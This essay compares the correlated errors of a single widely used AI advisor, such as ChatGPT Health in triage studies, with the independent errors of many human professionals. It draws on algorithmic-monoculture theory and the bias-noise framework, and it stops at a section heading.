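# Correlated errors of one AI advisor at scale versus independent errors across many human professionals

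## What shared and independent errors are in professional advice

People take medical, legal and financial questions to professionals and, increasingly, to AI models such as ChatGPT. Both make mistakes, but they differ in how one mistake relates to another, which an accuracy score does not measure.

Suppose a thousand people have worsening asthma. They can still talk, but their breathing shows early signs of failing and they need emergency care. If each asks a different doctor, and the doctors err independently and get four in five urgent questions right, about 800 people go to hospital and about 200 wait at home. If they all ask the same AI model, which also gets four in five urgent questions right, probably nearly all of them go to hospital or nearly all wait, depending on how well the model handles this kind of asthma. The doctors and the model are equally accurate over all urgent questions,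 but the doctors' mistakes are spread across every kind of case, while the model's are concentrated in a few.

The asthma patient comes from an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes the evaluation. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes (case descriptions for testing a diagnostician) across 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each. The team ran every vignette under 16 conditions, such as changing the patient's race or gender or adding someone who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions. The tool did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions. In the asthma case, its explanation identified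 early warning signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

An AI advisor can make such a mistake quite consistently. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that in one simulation, ChatGPT Health sent a suffocating woman to a future appointment in 84% of attempts. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The 84% also cannot be compared with a human error rate, because the physicians in the study set the standard and did not take the test themselves.

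### The basic terms

A *shared error* is a mistake that one advisor repeats across many similar cases, or that several advisors make across such cases for the same reason. For example, a model wrongly advises one asthma patient to wait, then gives the next patient the same advice. An *independent error* is a mistake that is no more or less likely in one consultation because it happened in another. If a tired doctor misreads a blood result, a colleague across town is no more likely to misread one that day.

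A *case type* is a group of consultations similar enough that one model would tend to handle them the same way, such as those about worsening asthma in adults who can still speak in full sentences. The boundaries depend on the model as well as the disease. Digital Health reports that most of ChatGPT Health's recommendations moved toward less urgent care when family or friends in the vignettes made light of the symptoms. Two patients with equally severe asthma may therefore belong to different case types if a relative of one of them plays down the symptoms.

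*Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly an error in one consultation or advisor predicts an error in another. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always come together. If two consultations each go wrong with probability p, and both go wrong with probability P, then

ρ = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose two patients with the same unusual rash each have a 10% chance of being misdiagnosed. If the errors are independent, both patients are misdiagnosed 1% of the time, and the correlation between the errors, ρ, is 0. If the errors always occur together, both are misdiagnosed 10% of the time and ρ is 1. If both are misdiagnosed 5.5% of the time, ρ is 0.5.

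The correlation arises because nobody knows beforehand which types of case a model handles badly, so its failure with one patient is a reason to expect it to fail the next patient of that type. One doctor's failure is usually a weaker reason to expect other doctors to fail. Even so, human errors are not wholly independent, because a case in which a good doctor missed the diagnosis may be hard for other doctors too.

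*Bias* is how far the average of a set of judgements is above or below the true value, and *noise* is unwanted scatter among judgements that should be the same. Suppose ten doctors assess a patient whose true risk of a heart attack is 20%. Their estimates average 12%, so their bias is −8 percentage points. The estimates range from 3% to 25%, and that scatter is noise. A model that returned 12% every time would have the same bias but no noise.

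*Calibration* is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often the advisor is right at that confidence. A dermatologist who is "90% sure" that each of a group of moles is harmless is well calibrated if nine in ten turn out to be. *Referral* means sending a person on to another professional or service, with a stated urgency, as when a family doctor sends a patient with an irregular heartbeat to a cardiologist within the week. Referral can fail through *under-triage*, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, or *over-triage*, which means rating it as more urgent.

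Digital Health reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-reacted in 64.8% of low-risk cases. Errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in an overall average, but that does not help a patient whose emergency was under-triaged. An advisor can therefore show little bias across all its cases and a large bias within each case type.

### Why a model's mistakes repeat and professionals' mistakes scatter

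A model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and every conversation with a given model uses the same weights. The developer's training methods and standing instructions are also the same for all its users. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) credits that model with bringing better health answers to "all free users", including meaningful gains in recognising when someone may need urgent care. Everyone on the free plan receives such an improvement together and is also exposed to any weakness that remains.

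A single design choice can have the same reach. The legal charity JUSTICE, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026), points to evidence that designing chatbots to be warm makes them more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate responses. If so, one developer's decision about tone lowers the quality of advice for people who sound vulnerable, wherever they live.

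Answers from a single model still vary somewhat. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and people describe the same symptom differently. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have also been able to connect their medical records, so two people with the same complaint may supply very different information. But the model's weights stay the same, so a weakness in them will show up again whenever similar information comes in.

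Human professionals differ from one another in more ways than copies of one AI advisor do. Two doctors who see the same patient may have trained in different places and have different past cases in mind. One may have missed a blood clot last year and now test for clots readily. The other may be at the end of a night shift, or work in a clinic that usually waits a day to see what happens. These influences push in different directions, and a mistake caused by one of them tends to stay with one doctor or clinic.

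Doctors do share some causes of error. The guidelines used as the answer key in the Mount Sinai test also guide practising physicians, and a fault in one of them would lead thousands of doctors who have never met to make the same error. Only measurement can show how independent human errors really are.

### How many people now ask an AI model

The harm from a shared error grows with the number of people who receive it. OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions in July 2026, up from the more than 230 million it reported in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The July figure may already be low, because ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a November interview with a ChatGPT product lead, puts the service's total at 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier.

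These are a company's counts of its own customers, but an outside study also finds that health is a very common subject. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of Americans gave researchers a year of their ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026. Of the adults' 3.4 million conversations, 10.2% were mainly about health and medicine, the largest share of 28 subjects. About half of the participants had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject. The panel was opt-in, so it may not match American users as a whole.

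At this scale, even a rare type of case involves many people. If one health user in 10,000 describes a particular unusual presentation in a given week, that is 30,000 people. A doctor who saw a hundred patients a week for forty years would see the same presentation about twenty times.

Use is also concentrated. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of these people use both. The more strongly the two models' errors correlate, the less useful the second model is as a second opinion.

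OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that about 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day. This figure is often repeated, sometimes incorrectly. Mount Sinai says that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. Digital Health describes those users as US adults. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* refers to ChatGPT in general but also describes the users as Americans. The subtitle of OpenAI's document is about Americans, which probably explains part of the confusion.

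The figure of 40 million people a day counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, not just users of ChatGPT Health, the product whose error rates Mount Sinai measured. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported this global figure on January 5, two days before ChatGPT Health opened to what OpenAI called "a small group of early users", with a waitlist for the rest. Very few of the 40 million therefore had the product at the time. Even among people with access to it, OpenAI later found, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

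A different 40 million figure has circulated since November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about someone else's healthcare.

For law, the best available source is a survey, and a much smaller one. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) covers 3,287 people across the UK, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 (about one in six) had discussed it with an AI chatbot. Many asked about housing, employment, debt or family matters, which largely fall outside legal aid, so for some of them the realistic alternative may have been no advice at all. Artificial Lawyer notes that others used the chatbot to check what their lawyer had told them.

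OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning. This is again the company's own figure, and it includes both people who want to spend less on takeaways and people deciding where to put their pension.

### What the disagreement is about

Some argue that a shared advisor is riskier than its accuracy suggests, because its mistakes affect whole groups of people at once. The underlying condition is called *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decisions of one kind rely on the same algorithm. Others argue that a consistent advisor improves on inconsistent human judgement, because it treats like cases alike and its developer can correct a fault for everyone in one place. Sceptics say this contrast is exaggerated, because professionals share textbooks, guidelines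 and blind spots, while a model's answers vary with wording and context.

The choice between these views matters most when an advisor reaches the limit of what it can safely handle. A wrong first guess does less damage if the advisor expresses appropriate doubt and promptly refers the person to someone who can examine them. If the advisor sounds sure and makes no referral, there may be no further check. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, when a second opinion is harder to get. User satisfaction is a poor safeguard. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but someone who has just received false reassurance may well find it helpful too. In law, the Legal Services Board's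 *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists directing people to regulated or specialist help among the areas where consumer protection is weakest.

Developers and regulators cannot fix every fault in an AI advisor at once, so they need to decide which failures of calibration and referral deserve the most attention when the advisor repeats them across millions of consultations. Ranking faults by average error rate would not distinguish a mistake scattered among patients from one that affects everyone with a certain kind of asthma.

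## The case that one shared advisor is riskier than its accuracy suggests

When all the farmers in a region plant the same variety of a crop, one disease can take the whole harvest. Computer-security researchers similarly argue that if most machines run the same program, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can reach most machines. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, note that the comparison with crops has since spread to hiring and lending. They quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

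The comparison with crops suggests that a shared algorithm helps in normal times but does harm when conditions change and everyone who relies on it fails together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that this comparison proves little by itself. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

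In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms cannot see it and must rely on an imperfect ranking. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with accuracy θ_H, or use the one algorithm on the market, with accuracy θ_A. A ranking with higher accuracy tends to be closer to the true order. The two firms' staffs err independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

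The theorem needs two conditions. One is a *preference for the first position*. Take two rankings, equally accurate and made independently, that disagree about who is best. The condition holds if the person at the top of one list is still worth more, on average, than the person in second place on that same list:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two people on one list and σ₁ is the value of the top person on the other. This amounts to saying that the firm that hires second does better with a fresh ranking than with a copy of the one its rival has just used, if both are equally accurate.

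The other condition is a *preference for weaker competition*. It holds if the firm that hires second gets a better person, on average, when its rival used a less accurate ranking. That rival is more likely to pass over the best candidate.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both firms use it, their two hires are worth less in total than if both had relied on their staff.

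Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as each firm's staff and slowly improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff, because an independent ranking is more useful to it than a copy of its rival's. The firm would switch to a perfect algorithm, so at some level of accuracy in between, it does equally well with either. But it would do better than this if both firms used staff, because its rival would be a weaker competitor. Both firms are therefore worse off sharing the algorithm than if neither had adopted it. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, adopting it becomes strictly the better choice for each firm, but both are still worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox in traffic, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

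An example with three candidates shows the size of the effect. Ann is worth 100 to either firm, Ben 50 and Cal 0. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let that factor be 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The staff then put Ann first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. The average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

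| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice in either column, so both firms adopt it and average 61.9. They would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept using their staff's rankings. The difference comes mostly from Ann. Both firms pass her over when the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate staff rankings, she goes unhired only 11.6% of the time. Each firm's staff are worse than the algorithm at spotting her, but one firm's staff may spot her when the other's miss her.

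The loss here is about 0.2%, and it appears only when the algorithm puts Ann first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm were less accurate, the two firms would not both adopt it, and if it were more accurate, both would gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in a different three-candidate example. They also found cases with no loss. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, a firm does equally well whether it copies its rival's ranking or makes an equally accurate one of its own. With 15 candidates and one particular kind of noise, copying can even be better. The theorem shows that a better algorithm can lower the quality of decisions, but not how often this happens.

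### People whom every system fails

The theorem counts only what the hires are worth to the firms, but the people who are not hired may also have a complaint. Suppose one employer rejects good applicants for an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this does not wrong the applicants, since employers have no general duty to choose efficiently. But if most employers use one algorithm with the same quirk, the same people are rejected for job after job. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and that an irrelevant reason is not enough. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarises their argument as saying that such "systemic exclusion" is unfair even if the algorithm's overall accuracy is high.

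Several algorithms are often about equally accurate but wrong about different people. Creel and Hellman propose picking one of them at random for each decision, so that no one is misjudged every time.

In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the problem, which they named *outcome homogenization*. It is the observed rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate to expect if the systems failed independently. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to f_k,

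H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse the same good borrower 0.1% of the time. If all three instead refuse the same borrower 2% of the time, that is 20 times the independent rate (H = 20). Each lender's own error rate is 10% in both cases, so no audit of a single lender would reveal the difference.

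Bommasani and colleagues then tested what raises H. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Building different systems on one large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on a single dataset had more failures in common than models adapted from a shared pretrained model, contrary to the prediction. Knowing whether two products share an underlying model is therefore not enough to tell whether they fail the same people.

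Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for the pattern in commercial products. They used an audit that tested nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on the same eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. Three rival systems attempted each task. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives the published error rates for four of the datasets and the values of H calculated from them.

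| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | about 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | about 5 |
| Sentiment of a text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | about 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

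H is largest where the systems are most accurate, partly because the expected rate in its denominator becomes tiny. On FLUENT, all three systems fail together on only 1% of recordings, but the best system fails on only 1.9%, so its two rivals both fail on about half of the recordings it fails on. If the failures were independent, both rivals would fail on about 0.2% of those recordings. A user whose speech the best system fails on therefore has much less to gain from switching than you would expect from the rivals' accuracy.

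Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any system. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether systems agree too much always depends on what the researcher assumes independence looks like. Toups and colleagues tested whether difficulty could explain the overlap and found that about a quarter of the examples would have to be about 3.5 times harder than average, which they considered extreme. They also easily labelled a sample of the photographs that all three systems had got wrong. Even if difficulty is the cause, a person whom every system gets wrong is no better off.

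Product improvements mostly helped people who already had a system that worked for them. On average, only 10% of a system's gains from one year to the next were on cases that both its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. When Amazon's sentiment system became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, it fixed 78 of the cases that all three systems had failed, but created 78 new ones. In *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Creel suggests that providers may not know that their systems all fail the same people, since each sees only its own results.

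One result in the study complicates the contrast between correlated AI errors and independent human errors. Two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged whether 656 skin lesions were malignant, and biopsies provided the correct answers. Both members of each pair misjudged the same lesion more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and this excess was larger for the dermatologists. The models' joint failures were 8.2 percentage points above the independent rate for the darkest skin, where their overlap was worst, and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors are too few to show how correlated doctors' errors are in general.

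The largest field study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play computer games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position decides whether to recommend them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If those decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

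When the researchers ran a sample of applicants through all 495 available models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52. The models differed from position to position, but they all used the same game results. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days, so one bad session affected every application a person made during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They found that rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently, and they suggest that the excess may therefore be peculiar to centralised algorithms. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters wrote the applications to be equally appealing. That left employers with little to agree about, whereas real applicants differ in ways that any two employers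 might notice. The pymetrics data also do not show which rejections were mistakes.

The same study shows that an average can hide failures in hiring, as it can in advice. When all applications were pooled, pymetrics' models passed the usual US test for discriminatory effect. Under this test, each racial group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants.

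### Where the hiring theorem stops applying

In the theorem, a shared ranking does harm because the firms want the same people. Once one firm has hired Ann, the other must choose from whoever is left, and a copy of the first firm's ranking is a poor guide to that choice. Patients do not normally compete for good advice. A model that correctly sends one woman with chest pain to hospital can still give the next patient the right answer. The expected number of good answers is the number of consultations multiplied by the advisor's accuracy, however strongly the errors are correlated. If everyone moves from advisors who are right 57% of the time to one that is right 60% of the time, more people get good advice on average.

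The theorem has been applied to settings it does not fit. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites it, along with Braess' paradox, in warning against courts and other legal institutions all relying on one system for risk assessments or sentencing. The paper reasonably warns that such a system might miss extenuating circumstances in case after case. But giving one defendant the correct sentence does not leave a worse one for the next defendant, so neither the theorem nor the paradox adds support to the warning.

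In some cases, one person's advice affects what another person's is worth. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) studies one such case, using data from Moroccan cereal farms. If many farms follow the same model, an error in it makes them all apply too much fertiliser, or too little, at the same time. The paper assumes the cost to everyone grows with the square of the total imbalance. Suppose 100 farms are each 10 kilograms off. If their errors are independent, and as likely to be too high as too low, the total is typically off by about 100 kilograms. If all the farms make the same error, the total is off by 1,000 kilograms and the cost is 100 times as large, although no single farm got worse advice.

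Investment advice probably belongs in the same category as fertiliser. If a chatbot tells millions of people to sell the same fund in the same week, buyers become scarce, and each seller gets a lower price because the others received the same advice. The effect is milder in medicine, where a model that suddenly sent everyone with a certain harmless rash to the emergency department would make people with heart attacks wait longer. Most medical and legal questions are not like this, though, and for them the case against a shared advisor has to rest on something other than the theorem.

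### What carries over to patients and clients

As in the hiring theorem, hospitals could each make a sensible choice and together create a fragile system, but they would not have to compete for patients for this to happen. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) argue in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that every hospital ought to adopt the best available AI, because hospitals have a duty not to harm their patients and using anything worse would harm some of them. Marketing and the fear of looking second-rate push hospitals toward the same choice. The leading system then gathers the most data, which widens its lead. Eventually one system might read nearly every chest X-ray, which would give medicine a single point of failure.

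Sparrow and Hatherley say that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while an AI's mistakes may affect hundreds of thousands. They add that doctors who trust the system and are out of practice working without it are less likely to notice the problem early. A backup system would help, but they expect it to be expensive, and sometimes impossible if one product has driven out its competitors.

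The comparison between dozens and hundreds of thousands is not quite fair, because the AI's patients would otherwise have seen thousands of doctors, whose separate mistakes might add up to just as many injuries. But it does show that a single fault in the AI can reach all of those patients before anyone corrects it.

A shared advisor's failures may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of person. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns that chatbots can do harm "at scale" and may give systematically worse advice to people with little formal education or limited health literacy. Such a person describes symptoms the same way in every consultation, much as the pymetrics applicants used one set of game results in every application. If that way of speaking confuses the model, it may fail them every time, whereas it may fail someone with a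 single unusual illness only once. Their situation is the closest parallel in advice to that of Creel and Hellman's excluded job-seeker.

Sharing one advisor also makes a second opinion less useful. Toups and colleagues give the example of a patient who gets round one bad judgement by seeing another doctor, which does not work if everyone the patient can turn to fails in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a paper on training several accurate models that rarely all fail together, argues more generally that "try another place" protects people far less when errors are correlated. Suppose two advisors each get one urgent case in five wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time, and if the second advisor is the same model in a different app, the figure could approach 20%.

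Advice closes off other options less firmly than hiring does. Jain and colleagues judge the severity of a bottleneck by its pervasiveness (how many people and opportunities it affects) and its strictness (how firmly it blocks them). A hiring algorithm can be both pervasive and strict. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is pervasive but not strict, because it doesn't prevent anyone from calling a doctor. This counts in favour of shared advice over shared selection, at least for people who can reach and afford a doctor.

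In two other respects, however, the advised person is worse off than the job applicant. First, an applicant needs only one employer to say yes, and will recognise the offer when it comes. A patient who hears "wait" from two advisors and "go to hospital" from a third has the right answer but no sure way of telling which it is. H leaves this patient out because it counts only the people whom every system fails. Second, an applicant knows about each rejection and can keep trying, whereas a patient whom a model has wrongly reassured has a reason to stop looking.

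## The case that one consistent advisor beats scattered human judgement

Defenders of a shared advisor point out that the many professionals it would replace often disagree about the same case. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people overlook how much damage this disagreement does. They measure the disagreement with a *noise audit*, in which professionals from one organisation separately judge the same cases. Before an audit at one insurance company, executives typically guessed that two underwriters' premiums for the same file would differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%. If two quotes averaged $10,000, a difference that large would mean one was $7,250 and the other $12,750.

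### Why scatter counts as error

Their central equation splits error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

*Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the judgements and the truth, and noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. The equation follows from writing each judgement's error as b + nᵢ, where b is the bias and nᵢ is the remainder. Squaring this gives b² + 2bnᵢ + nᵢ². The nᵢ average zero by definition, so averaging over the judgements removes the middle term and leaves the squared bias plus the squared noise.

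The ten doctors in the earlier example assess a patient with a 20% risk of a heart attack. Suppose their estimates are 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 17, 21 and 25%. The average is 12%, so the bias is −8 points, and the noise is 6.7 points. The mean squared error is 64 + 45.2 = 109.2. A model that predicts 12% every time has the same bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is 64. Even a model that predicts 10% every time has a lower error than the doctors, at 100, although it is more biased.

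Scatter in professionals' estimates would do little harm if someone averaged them before acting, but a patient usually hears only one. Errors about different people don't cancel either. An insurer loses customers when it charges too much and money when it charges too little, so both kinds of error add to its costs.

But under the equation, consistency alone does not reduce the expected error. Suppose a hospital picks one of the ten doctors at random and gives every such patient that doctor's estimate. The expected mean squared error is still 109.2, because the hospital is as likely to pick the doctor who says 3% as the one who says 21%. A shared estimate is an improvement only if it is close to the doctors' average, or closer to the truth. A model that has learned from many doctors may well come close to their average, but someone has to check this for each case type.

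Squared error can also be a poor guide when a decision depends on whether an estimate crosses a threshold. Suppose doctors recommend a drug to anyone whose estimated risk is 10% or more. Six of the ten estimates reach that level, so about six in ten such patients would get the drug. A model that gave every patient an estimate of 9.7% would have a mean squared error of 106, lower than the doctors', but none of the patients would get the drug.

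### Who is left out when firms share an algorithm

*Noise* is mainly about scatter within organisations. Hedden and Raghavan consider one algorithm serving a whole sector and conclude that critics have exaggerated the dangers. Raghavan himself helped start that criticism, as one of the two people who proved the hiring theorem.

Some reject the objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom one firm passes over may be at the top of the list when the next firm hires, because the people ranked higher already have jobs. Separate algorithms seem to get more people hired only if we assume that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which would mean that separate algorithms somehow create extra jobs.

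Giving each firm its own hiring algorithm does not clearly protect disadvantaged groups. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants. If the firms share an algorithm, a whole group is left jobless only if the algorithm ranks all its members in the bottom ten. Ninety different algorithms are unlikely to all rank the group that low, but its members can miss out even with high rankings. An applicant whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm ranks a different person first. Which arrangement is worse for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect.

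Separate algorithms don't guarantee that people take turns missing out, either. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person. One ranks the candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, and the other ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann, so Ann and Cal get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben is left out again.

This defence relies on jobs being scarce, which good advice is not. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that every film jury could give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize, although they expect competing juries to want to differ. They leave medicine to future work, but a correct diagnosis is more like a film prize than a job. If every advisor overlooks the same kind of asthma, patients who have it miss out on good advice and no other patient gains it. The exclusion objection therefore still applies to advice, even if Hedden and Raghavan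 have answered it for hiring.

They also consider whether a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects. If every firm uses the same score, a rejected applicant learns nothing that she can use at the next firm. They reply that a sensible algorithm would account for new qualifications, and that the freedom to keep applying mostly benefits people with time and money.

The opposite worry is that a single algorithm is a single target for *gaming*, meaning raising a score without becoming a better candidate. Separate algorithms would still tempt applicants, who could choose one firm and game its algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan think that averaging many different scores would discourage gaming, because a trick would raise only one score, while real improvement would raise them all. When an algorithm gives advice, outsiders may have the strongest reason to game it. A drug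 company that learned how to get a dominant chatbot to recommend its product would reach all of that chatbot's users at once, whereas it has to persuade doctors practice by practice.

### What many separate judges know between them

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a job market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm scores an applicant at her true value plus a random error. If the firms share an algorithm, they all make the same error. If they judge separately, each makes its own error, and an applicant gets a job when her highest score passes the firms' common cutoff.

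With more firms, each applicant has more chances to be overrated, but so does everyone else, so the hiring cutoff rises until the number of people hired matches the number of jobs. When very many firms judge separately, the largest error in an applicant's favour is nearly the same for everyone, so the firms hire only the best applicants, even though each firm alone is a poor judge. Firms that share an algorithm make the same mistakes no matter how many of them there are. The advantage of separate firms depends on extreme errors being rare, as they are on a bell curve. If extreme errors are common enough, separate firms end up choosing at random.

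Applicants do better on average when firms share an algorithm. Someone who passes the cutoff at one firm passes it at all of them and can take the job she likes best. When firms judge separately, she can choose only among those that happened to rate her highly. But a shared algorithm is also riskier for applicants, because if it underrates a strong one, she loses every offer.

Peng and Garg also found that sending out many applications helps much less when firms share an algorithm, which reduces the advantage of people who can afford to do so. Shared advice might similarly reduce the advantage of people who can pay for several opinions, but this would not make people who could never afford a second opinion any better off.

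Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate judges have an advantage over one algorithm that is no better than each of them. They doubt the advantage is as large as the model suggests, because real judges do not err independently. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They also point out that firms can choose where to get their information, so a firm has a reason to use an independent source if it is valuable.

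### A limit on the loss from sharing

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that this freedom to choose limits the harm in the hiring theorem. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg worked on the original theorem.) The paper compares the total value of the people hired in two cases. In the first, someone assigns each firm the source of advice that is best for the firms as a whole. In the second, each firm chooses its own source and none could gain by switching; if there are several such outcomes, the comparison uses the worst. The first total divided by the second, called the *price of anarchy*, is never more than 2, however many firms and sources there are. If the best assignment produces hires worth 100, firms that choose for themselves get hires worth at least 50.

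The proof starts with the people hired under the best assignment, who are worth 100 in total. When firms choose for themselves, rivals may hire some of these people before the firms that would have hired them get their turn. If the people rivals take are worth 50 or more, the hires as a whole are worth at least 50, because they include those people. Otherwise, people worth more than 50 are still available when their original firms' turns come. Each of those firms could switch to the source it would have had under the best assignment and expect to do at least as well as if it hired the same person. Since no firm would gain by switching, the firms' hires must already be worth more than 50 in total.

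Kleinberg and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that losses in some markets come arbitrarily close to half the value. The result therefore rules out losing more than half, but it still allows a serious loss. The losses in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples were much smaller, at about 4% or less.

The bound also assumes that, for any two candidates, a source of advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as incorrectly. This assumption is particularly important for shared errors, because an algorithm that systematically undervalues one kind of candidate violates it. The guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and if the bias is unrestricted, the loss can be arbitrarily large. An AI model that consistently underestimates one kind of asthma has this sort of bias, so the theorem offers little reassurance about such errors.

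### Packing many judges into one algorithm

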